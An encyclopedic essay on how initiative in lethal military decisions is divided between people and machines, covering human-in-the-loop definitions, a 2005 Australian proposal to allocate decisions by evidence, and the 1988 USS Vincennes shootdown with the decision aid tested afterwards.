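# Dividing initiative between humans and machines in lethal military decisions

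## Who proposes, approves and stops an attack

In modern armed forces, people and machines share the work of a lethal attack. Radars and cameras detect movement, software sorts the results and may recommend a target, an officer gives an order, and the missile may steer itself over the last few kilometres. Some machines are decision aids, which inform or recommend and leave the action to a person. Others are autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. That definition is American and far from universal. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, contrast it with one from Britain's defence ministry, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher level intent", something no existing weapon can do. Tan, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons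 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), reported that there was still no agreement on the term.

Initiative is the power of a human or machine to start, approve, stop or carry out a step in an attack without waiting for the other. When either may begin or interrupt an action, the arrangement is called mixed initiative. Humans and machines have both caused and prevented disasters, so the right division is not obvious. The human side is also usually several people. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), count three to six for one small attack drone in Ukraine: a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision.

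### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to impact. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out its steps in order. The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), but an attack still has to go through much the same steps.

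A sensor detects an object that might be a target. Many such objects turn out not to be targets, and the staff discard them or enter them on a no-strike list. Analysts point more sensors at the rest and pin down their positions until they reach what the military calls positive identification. The danger at this stage is misidentifying a civilian, a friendly force or a protected site as a lawful target.

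Someone must then judge whether the attack is lawful. Under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, the duty of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians who take no part in the fighting. The duty of proportionality requires them to refrain when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

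A commander decides whether to attack, using an estimate of the damage to the surroundings. The order then goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it before they fire. Under *JP 3-60*, the people running the attack keep checking the target's identity throughout the engagement, because a bus, for example, may turn into the road. If one does, they abort if that is still possible with the weapon they are using. On an aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles, detection and identification can happen almost at once, and the approval step becomes shorter too.

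Each step involves four powers. A party that can propose may put an action before somebody who can order it. A party that can approve must consent before anything happens. A party with a veto can stop what another party has ordered but cannot start anything. A party with the fourth power can act if nobody objects. The table applies these powers to an invented case in which a small team with a drone and targeting software watches a truck at night.

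| Step | Propose | Approve | Veto | Act if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software marks a moving truck | An analyst agrees to spend camera time on it | A supervisor dismisses it as ordinary traffic | The camera follows the truck unless the analyst redirects it |
| Identify | Software labels it a rocket launcher | The analyst confirms the label | A second analyst, who sees fruit crates, strikes the label out | The label enters the shared map unless someone corrects it |
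| Judge lawfulness | Software estimates the harm to bystanders | The commander accepts the estimate on legal advice | A match with the no-strike list blocks the attack | The estimate stands unless someone questions it |
| Decide | A staff officer recommends a strike | The commander orders it | Higher headquarters refuses | The strike stays on the schedule unless the commander removes it |
| Fire | A computer offers a weapon and a moment | A crew member presses the release | The pilot holds fire | The weapon launches at the end of a countdown unless someone stops it |
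| Watch | Software flags a figure near the truck | The commander confirms that the attack may go on | An observer calls a halt | The missile flies on unless someone speaks up |
| Abort | The observer asks for an abort | The commander must agree before the missile turns away | The operator turns it away on her own authority | The missile turns away when it loses the target, unless the operator overrides it |

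The difference between approval and veto matters when the operator does not respond, whether because she is distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming. A machine that needs her approval will not attack, while one that may act unless she objects will go ahead. The power to propose targets also matters, because the operator can approve only the options she is shown and may not know what was left out.

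### What "in the loop" leaves out

Public debate reduces the question of who proposes, approves and stops an attack to whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) quotes the definitions that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an overseer can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input.

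Under the American definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that a person has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no human involvement after launch. Human Rights Watch's definition differs in that it allows the machine to select the target, as long as a person gives the command.

The phrase covers different kinds of control, as two weapons show. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets. Its computer plots each rocket's path and, for those heading towards a protected area, works through more than 800 possible interceptions within seconds. It then displays the best one and waits for permission. The operator can approve it, pick another plan from the list or assign a particular launcher by hand, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. Spike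 NLOS is a missile with a range of up to 32 kilometres that sends back live video from its nose. Lockheed Martin, its American seller, advertises "man-in-the-loop control" in *Spike NLOS*, which lets the operator redirect the missile or abort the attack in flight.

Iron Dome and Spike both have a human in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition. The Iron Dome operator has seconds to approve or reject the machine's proposal before anything is launched, while the Spike operator supervises an attack already under way and can veto it. If the operator does nothing, Iron Dome doesn't fire and a rocket may land on a town, whereas a Spike missile continues toward its target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, count Iron Dome among the weapons with a human *on* the loop.

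Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which part of the attack the loop refers to. For example, a fighter pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases an AMRAAM missile, which finds the target with its own radar and steers to it. According to *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, the human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the missile's guidance.

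DiNapoli objects more sharply that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person knows or does. The US Army's C-RAM gun fires at incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do it that some critics consider the operator out of the loop altogether. A NATO working group, cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, listed what real control would require: freedom to choose, the means to change what the system does, time to use them, a sufficient grasp of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The C-RAM operator plainly has too little time to meet this standard.

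A finer scale exists. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human can abort.
5. A program does both with no further human part.

The same weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for targets by itself inside an area the operator marks on a map, or follow a laser to a target a person has picked. The Royal Air Force ordered the laser version because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow the missile to choose its own targets.

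### Two kinds of error

The law forbids attacking people or objects that should be spared. It does not generally punish an attacker for failing to attack a permissible target, but that mistake can also lead to deaths, as when a defence battery lets a missile through.

Reducing the number of missed attackers often increases the number of innocent people hit, and vice versa. Suppose 100 vehicles approach a checkpoint and ten of them carry bombs. The guards, or a program, give each vehicle a score for suspicion. If they fire only at vehicles with very high scores, they might stop six of the bombers and hit one innocent vehicle. If they also fire at lower scores, they might stop nine and hit twelve innocent vehicles. As long as the scores of innocent and guilty vehicles overlap, changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. Better evidence, or more time to gather it, can reduce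 both.

How sure someone should be before attacking depends on how bad a wrongful attack would be compared with a missed one. By a simple expected-harm calculation, someone who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad should fire only when at least 90 per cent sure. Military planners make the same trade-off without numbers. For fleeting targets, *JP 3-60* has commanders balance the risk to civilians and friendly troops against the danger of not engaging. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more careful coordination.

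The four powers affect these errors differently. If one more person has a veto, the attacks that go ahead can only be some or all of those already ordered, so wrongful attacks fall or stay level and missed targets rise or stay level. Letting a machine act unless someone objects tends to have the opposite effect. But this assumes that everyone else behaves as before, and an officer who knows that a colleague will check the target may check it less carefully. People are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that this bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions that a machine has already made.

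### The human as hazard and as hero

In *The Human Contribution*, the British psychologist James Reason described the people who run dangerous systems both as a hazard, a component whose errors and violations cause accidents, and as heroes who improvise to rescue a failing system. Researchers had studied the hazard at length but the heroic recoveries rather little.

Two hospital cases in his chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* illustrate the contrast. In one, a doctor three days into his post agreed to supervise a spinal injection, a task outside his duties, because nobody else seemed available and he wanted to help. He handed over a drug that should never go into the spine. The colleague giving the injection questioned the drug aloud, but the supervisor missed the point, and the 18-year-old patient died. In the other case, a surgeon operating on a baby's heart left a swab inside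 the chest and ignored the scrub nurse's count. The nurse had no power to operate, but after ten minutes she improvised a veto by announcing that she would pass him no more instruments. This forced him to look, and he found the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery.

Both the doctor and the nurse departed from the routine, and Reason argues that the same variability produces accidents and rescues. Managers try to remove it with procedures and automation, but in doing so they also remove the small adjustments that keep an imperfect system safe. Reason, in *Human error* (2000), quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability "a dynamic non-event". People keep things safe by constant adjustment, and safe outcomes attract no attention. Records of war have the same gap, since a mistaken strike may lead to an inquiry but a soldier's correct decision to hold fire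 seldom does.

Reason recognised that the hero's improvisations can have drawbacks. He cites a study of 26 nurses at nine hospitals who met everyday obstacles with quick local fixes on 93 per cent of occasions, which kept care going but hid the faults from the people who could have repaired them. He also thought that automation may only move human error elsewhere rather than remove it. For example, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy blamed the crew, but federal investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A program that replaces the person who fires a weapon likewise carries the mistakes of whoever designed and tested it. However, Reason's account applies to combat only by analogy, because the hospital staff had no enemy trying to deceive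 them.

### Two ways to set the division

One way to divide these powers, proposed in Australia in 2005, is to give each step to humans, machines or a combination of the two, depending on which measurably performs it better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave one reason that machines might perform some steps better. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that he suggested weapons without fear or anger might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers have, though he saw "daunting problems" in achieving this.

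The other way is to reserve certain steps for humans, or for machines, on principle, regardless of how well each performs. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that whoever decides to kill must acknowledge the target as a person, which a machine cannot do. On that view, no error rate would be low enough to qualify a machine to make the decision. If a fair trial found that a machine made half as many mistakes as trained officers in choosing targets, a division by evidence would give the choice to the machine, unless some combination of the two did better still. A principle that reserves the choice for humans would leave it with the officers, perhaps with the machine as their adviser.

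## The 2005 Australian proposal to divide initiative by evidence

Dale Lambert and Jason Scholz, two scientists at Australia's defence research organisation, proposed dividing initiative by evidence in *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005). Most of their paper concerns network-centric warfare, an American doctrine of the time. Its supporters expected forces linked by good networks to share one picture of the battle and coordinate themselves. Lambert and Scholz liked the idea but thought it rested on naive assumptions about people. They cited experiments at the University of Melbourne in which more detail, more reliable information, more direct control and more communication could each make command teams less effective. People took on more than they could handle without noticing.

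Their alternative was "ubiquitous command and control", which Lambert had first described in 1999. Every ship, aircraft and missile would carry its own software for making command decisions, so an enemy could not paralyse the force by destroying its headquarters. People and machines would make contract-like agreements about who does what, and a machine better placed to act could prevail over a senior officer. One model was eBay, where huge numbers of buyers and sellers trade without anyone commanding them. *Ubiquitous command and control* (2007) predicted that military command would work this way in the 2020s and 2030s. Software now proposes targets, but armed forces still assign command by rank.

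### Heroes and hazards

Lambert and Scholz base their rule for dividing initiative on Reason's contrast between the human as hazard and the human as hero. Their examples of heroes are the people who rescued Apollo 13 and grandmasters who play more than forty games of blindfold chess at once. As examples of hazard, they give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which they misdate to 1987. They add that the same people are often both heroes and hazards, so an armed force cannot solve the problem by recruiting only heroes.

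Lambert and Scholz therefore propose that machines leave a person alone when her decision is likely to prove heroic. When it is likely to be hazardous, a decision aid should help her or, possibly, a machine should override her. They admit that the override is "highly contentious". If an order breaks the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire, they ask only that the machine be able "to at least question the order". They want the balance of initiative between people and machines to be "determined empirically, rather than on the basis of a priori belief".

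Such evidence could also take initiative away from machines. If officers with a decision aid attacked more civilians than officers without one, and did no better at stopping real attackers, the aid would have to be withdrawn. The proposal rejects "a priori machine subordination", the assumption that the machine must always rank below the person.

### Competency before authority

A machine that takes over a person's job would also take over the competency, responsibility and authority that go with it. Lambert and Scholz insist that these come in that order. Suppose a drone's software has proved better than any nearby crew at telling lorries from buses. Because of that competency, it agrees to identify the vehicles in a convoy. The agreement makes it responsible for the identification. It receives the authority the job requires, perhaps to redirect another aircraft's camera, only after taking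 on that responsibility. An officer's authority, by contrast, comes with her rank and covers matters on which a sergeant may know more.

They took the three terms from two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann assume that "only humans command". They use "dangerous command" to mean holding authority without accepting responsibility for its use, and they put automated weapons in that category because a machine cannot accept responsibility. The human commander may end up in "ineffectual command", still answerable for the results but with less power over them.

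Lambert and Scholz write that machines "must accept" responsibility, but they never explain how anyone could hold a machine to account. In their most elaborate scheme for agreements, a party that breaks a contract is liable for damages, but damages do little for the families of people killed by a missile.

A person might keep responsibility by making her decision earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could authorise a machine's actions in advance, by contract, when an operation is too fast or too slow for them to direct as it happens. The commander who agreed to the contract would answer for whatever the machine did within its terms. This would preserve much of the Australian proposal, but the machine's authority would again come from a commander, and Lambert and Scholz wanted it to come from agreements that need no commander.

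### The missile and the passenger train

Lambert and Scholz expected readers to object to automated military decisions on moral grounds. They replied that cars rival wars as a cause of death, and that carmakers automate decisions largely to make driving safer. They argued that automation could make missiles safer too. In their example, a commander sends a missile to destroy a railway bridge and, as it approaches, it detects or is alerted to a passenger train crossing. The missile should delay its strike until the train has gone. They called this moral judgment, though the missile would only be applying rules of engagement that people had programmed into it.

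The missile can only veto the strike temporarily, so the immediate result of a mistake is a missed target. It might run out of fuel before the train clears the bridge, or an ammunition train might cross in the meantime. A defender who learned of the rule could also park passenger carriages on the bridge. The general rule, which lets a machine override a hazardous officer, could in principle also let it fire when she would have held back, and the train example doesn't support giving a machine that power.

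People could overrule these weapons, which Lambert had called "moral weapons" in 1999 (a later section covers weapons that can refuse orders). The system could log each override for later review. This would discourage reckless overrides and provide some of the evidence the proposal needs, because every entry would record a disagreement between a person and a machine. If the strike goes ahead, the wreckage may show which was right. But the log would miss every case in which both made the same mistake. It might also lead an officer who expects an inquiry after each override to defer to the machine even when she knows it is wrong.

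### Predicting when people will fail

The rule works only if a person or program can tell beforehand whether someone is about to be a hero or a hazard. In 1983 a Boeing 767 ran out of fuel over Canada, partly because of fuelling errors and the crew's mistaken assumptions. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed it on a disused airstrip at Gimli using a sideslip, a manoeuvre that probably nobody at Boeing had imagined for an airliner. All 69 people aboard survived. Reason retells the story in Flight Safety Australia (2001). A program that judged the crew by their fuel calculations would have classed them as a hazard and might have taken the controls from the captain when only he could land the aircraft.

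Failure is partly predictable, though. The same article describes a study of 165 operations to correct the arteries of newborn babies' hearts, by 21 surgeons in 16 British hospitals. On average, an operation had seven mishaps, one of them life-threatening. The teams recovered from more than half of the life-threatening mishaps, but were less likely to recover after many small ones. A machine could count small mishaps and offer help as they mounted up. Reason also observes that similar situations keep provoking the same errors in different people, but calls successful recoveries "singular". It should therefore be easier to learn where people tend to fail than when someone will improvise brilliantly. That favours leaving people alone by default and helping them in situations where others have failed before.

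Even a good predictor would often interrupt sound decisions, because most decisions are sound. Suppose officers make 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A program flags 40 of the wrong ones (80 per cent) and 95 of the sound ones (10 per cent). About 70 per cent of its interventions would interrupt sound decisions. If the program only displays "Are you sure?", it may delay officers by a few seconds each time. If it overrides them, its decisions must be correct far more often than theirs in the cases it flags.

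The missile avoids the difficulty because it checks what is on the bridge without inferring the officer's state of mind. This is probably the most defensible form of the proposal, but it no longer depends on distinguishing heroic people from dangerous ones.

### What counts as better

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 vehicles, some civilian and some hostile, officers attack four civilian vehicles and let 20 attackers through, while a machine attacks eight civilian vehicles and lets five attackers through. The machine makes fewer errors in total, 13 compared with 24, but it makes four more wrongful attacks in exchange for missing 15 fewer attackers. It is therefore better only if a wrongful attack is less than 3.75 times as bad as a missed attacker. More trials would make the error counts more precise, but they could not determine what that ratio ought to be.

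Lambert and Scholz define the best course of action as the one that minimises the sum, over the moments that matter, of the difference between the intended effects and the expected state of the world, but they leave "difference" undefined. If a commander wants the bridge down by noon, someone has to decide whether a bridge still standing at noon is further from her intent than a fallen bridge and a trainload of dead passengers, and put a value on each outcome before the software can compare them.

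They could fairly answer that an officer who decides alone also uses such a weighting, and that her weighting is harder to inspect. Sometimes no weighting is needed. If the machine had attacked three civilian vehicles and let five attackers through, it would have done better than the officers on both counts. When the results conflict, a government could set the weighting in advance and use the trials to decide the rest.

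Rare disasters are harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine wrongly attacks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers would have to show it about 3,000 without a single wrongful attack. The result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, which an enemy would benefit from changing.

### Limits that no result may overturn

The proposal also contains fixed principles. Lambert and Scholz distinguish preferential requirements, which the system may trade off against each other, from critical requirements, typically fail-safe conditions, which it must meet at all times. A good record in trials would not be enough for the critical requirements, and the designers might have to supply a formal proof.

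This need not contradict the rest of the paper. A limit such as "never strike a passenger train" applies to people and machines alike and leaves open which of them decides everything else. Evidence could then determine how to divide the work within limits set on principle, but it can't determine what those limits should be. Someone who shares Sparrow's view that only a person may decide to kill could add "a human approves every attack" as another critical requirement, and no trial result would show that she was wrong.

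It is also unclear whether the missile's rules of engagement are critical requirements. Critical requirements must hold at all times, so nobody should be able to overrule the missile when it declines to strike under those rules, yet the proposal lets people do so and logs the decision. Formal proof is also limited, since it could show that the missile never strikes while its software registers a passenger train, but not that the sensor will recognise every passenger train in fog.

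### Fitts's list and its critics

The idea of giving each job to whoever does it better is older than computers on the battlefield. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues compared people with the machines of their day, in a report on the future of air traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce the 11 statements:

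| Humans did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
| Reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions | Doing many things at once |
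| Judgment | |

Machines have since overtaken people at several of the jobs in the left-hand column, such as storing information. Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would become able to do. The Australian proposal accommodates such changes better than any list, because jobs can be reassigned between people and machines in light of new measurements. The 1951 report also recommended that engineers consider machines that would monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, as the missile that stops for a train does, and that they be wary of expecting people to monitor machines.

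Critics of the list object that tasks cannot be divided cleanly between humans and machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation changes the human's work as well as removing part of it, and that people then adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Suppose software takes over labelling vehicles in video. The officer who used to study the video now checks the labels, and after a year she may be worse at reading the video herself. A trial that compared practised officers with the software would provide little evidence of how well she could catch its mistakes.

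De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation because people mostly automate what machines do better, and because many of the more elaborate models proposed to replace it have been shown to work only in laboratories. But they say the list is a theory meant to explain past choices about automation, not to guide new ones. That leaves little support for the Australian proposal, which is meant to guide such choices.

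More recently, some scholars of military technology have taken the criticism further, arguing that agency, the capacity to decide and act, arises from the interaction between person and machine and belongs to neither alone. If software ranks ten buildings as possible targets and an officer chooses the third, her choice depends on the ranking, and the ranking may depend on choices that earlier officers made. If these scholars are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the machine performs the step better.

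A trial can avoid this problem by comparing whole arrangements. One group of officers might see the software's ranking first, a second might record their own choice before seeing it, and a third might work with software that can veto their choice. The testers could count the wrongful attacks and missed targets in each group without having to decide how much of any choice was the officer's. This fits the Australian proposal, which aimed to offset the weaknesses of one part of the system with the strengths of another.

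A count of errors would not settle who is responsible. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* warns that responsibility can become unclear when networked units share decisions and AI tools shape their targeting. However, commanders have always relied on maps, scouts and staff officers and have still had to answer for their orders. The software's influence would excuse a commander only if it left her without the knowledge or time to refuse.

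## The USS Vincennes and the decision aids tested afterwards

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Lambert and Scholz cited the airliner, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, as an example of human hazard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American investigation, compared the computer tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code throughout, but the crew told their captain that a fighter was diving at them.

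### Seven minutes

Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 GMT *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* began shelling the boats. The airliner took off four minutes later from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Captain Will Rogers was directing the fight from the combat information centre, where the crew worked at radar consoles.

Identification depended partly on transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can reply on the channel called Mode III, but a reply on Mode II suggests a military aircraft. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760. The Vincennes crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used Mode II code 1100.

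The table follows Fogarty's timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What people did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require. Several people think they hear a report of F-14s. |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship begins radio warnings. |
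| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports code 1100 and a possible F-14. A colleague labels the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. A gun jams, and the ship turns so hard that books fall off desks. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | *Vincennes* tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. They agree but want a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge him. |
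| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent reach Rogers late in this minute. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles and 12,370 feet, then 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later, and the first hits after another 21. |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

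Some of what the captain believed was true. The aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was heading straight for his ship and had answered none of the warnings. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attack, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. He also gave weight to the aircraft being three or four miles off the centre line of its air corridor, though the corridor was 20 miles wide. The reports that the aircraft was transmitting code 1100 and diving were false. He held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft.

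### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The equipment was partly to blame for the false code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console, but he had to set by hand the distance at which a separate device queried transponders. He left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code.

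The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then reported repeatedly that it was descending, and was shouting by the end, although his console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure what is happening may unconsciously distort new facts to fit. The coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14 on its way to attack.

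Fogarty also gave a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out only distances, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes. Or he may have swapped the distance and the altitude. The internal circuit he used is not on the list of those the ship was taping, so investigators had to rely on people's memories.

The crew's memories of a descent are poor evidence of what anyone saw before the launch. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) write in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that five people at separate displays reported a descent. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted three besides the coordinator and doubted that they had reached the conclusion independently. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the aircraft descended through that height only as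 wreckage, half a minute after the missile struck.

The display made it easy to misjudge whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, with nothing to show which way it was changing. Hutchins and colleagues point out that an operator had to remember the earlier figure and subtract, often while following several other aircraft.

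The officer advising Rogers on air defence had a readout in front of him and did not check it, though one glance at the current figure would still have helped. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" had he relied solely on the computer's information.

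Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced man in the post that should have provided a second check. In the last two minutes, the inexperienced man pressed the "engage" button several times without selecting a weapon. A colleague waiting for him to authorise a guidance radar pressed the request button more than 20 times. People who struggle to press buttons in the right order under such pressure are unlikely to do mental subtraction well.

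### Objections to the official account

The first official account was wrong on most of the points that made the aircraft look hostile. Crowe initially said it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor, and diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty corrected him on all of these.

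Time's *blaming men not machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators were at fault, not Aegis. Fogarty wrote that the system "functioned as designed", but he also recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft automatically. The Navy would not have needed those changes if the design had been adequate.

The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A memorandum published with Fogarty's report directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

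The reviewers disagreed on how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, and argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, the crew's errors mattered less than the standing order to presume that any aircraft coming from Iran was hostile. An airliner whose pilot wasn't listening to the warning frequency had little chance of disproving that presumption in seven minutes. Crist also ordered the rule corrected.

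Another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The aircraft was not heading for *Sides*, which made his decision easier. But his other reasons applied equally to *Vincennes*: F-14s had little ability to attack ships, there were no suspicious radar emissions, and earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a pilgrim flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

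According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran's government maintains that the United States shot the airliner down recklessly after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and called the airliner's failure to answer warnings "significantly negligent". But Fogarty found that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. He also recorded that *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight.

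He investigated without the flight recorders, and the tapes could not show which buttons Rogers and his two closest advisers had pressed. He also worked for Central Command, which oversaw the force whose commander had agreed to the attack. These problems weaken his finding that nobody had been negligent, because it depended on what people said they knew and believed. They do not undermine the altitude record, which the crew of *Sides* corroborated.

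### The decision aid

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The programme also had to consider the opposite error. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* judged an approaching Iraqi aircraft harmless and held fire. The aircraft attacked, and dozens of his crew died. Rogers had that case in mind in July 1988.

The researchers first tested six pairs of officers, each playing a captain and his tactical action officer, on simulated versions of existing consoles. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 suspicious ships or aircraft. The teams periodically lost track of what was happening. They confused contact 7003 with 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and stuck to their first judgment of a threat after new information contradicted it. But most of the errors were omissions, such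 as failing to take defensive measures, as Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

A related study examined 103 judgments that such officers made about what was going on in 14 real incidents. The officers reached 87 per cent of these judgments by matching the situation to a familiar pattern, and the other 13 per cent by building a story to explain conflicting facts.

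The researchers designed their decision aid to support both habits. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes its main parts. One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path whenever an officer selected it. Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line. The panel also showed the range of each side's weapons. A second panel listed the actions that the rules of engagement called for and when each was due. Other panels ranked the contacts by priority and compared a selected aircraft with typical threats.

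Supporting pattern-matching risks repeating the error of the *Vincennes* crew, who matched the airliner to the attack they were expecting. A further panel, "basis for assessment", was meant to counter this by listing the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat, and what an officer had to assume to believe each answer. For Flight 655, it would have listed the climb and the civilian code as evidence against.

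The aid labelled contacts as threats or non-threats and prompted the officers to act, but it could not fire or block an order.

### What changed when crews used it

Eight expert teams then each worked through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the aid and two without, in varying order. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the aid 66 per cent of the time.

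Morrison and colleagues stopped each team at set points and asked which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the aid identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when the danger may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat.

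They also sent fewer messages relaying sensor data when they had the aid, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear up confusion, and fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or an aircraft's identity when the aid was available. The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

Several problems did not improve:

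- Teams were as often confused about where a contact was on the map, because the tested version did not link the aid to the map.
- They asked just as often whether a contact had responded to warnings, which the aid did not display.
- They issued no more of the required warnings, and were no more likely to point a fire-control radar at a contact as a signal. Some of the experts thought restraint was sensible there, since both actions can provoke an innocent party.
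- Questions about ambiguous orders became slightly more common, though the increase could have been chance. The researchers thought the aid had made officers more precise about which contact they meant.

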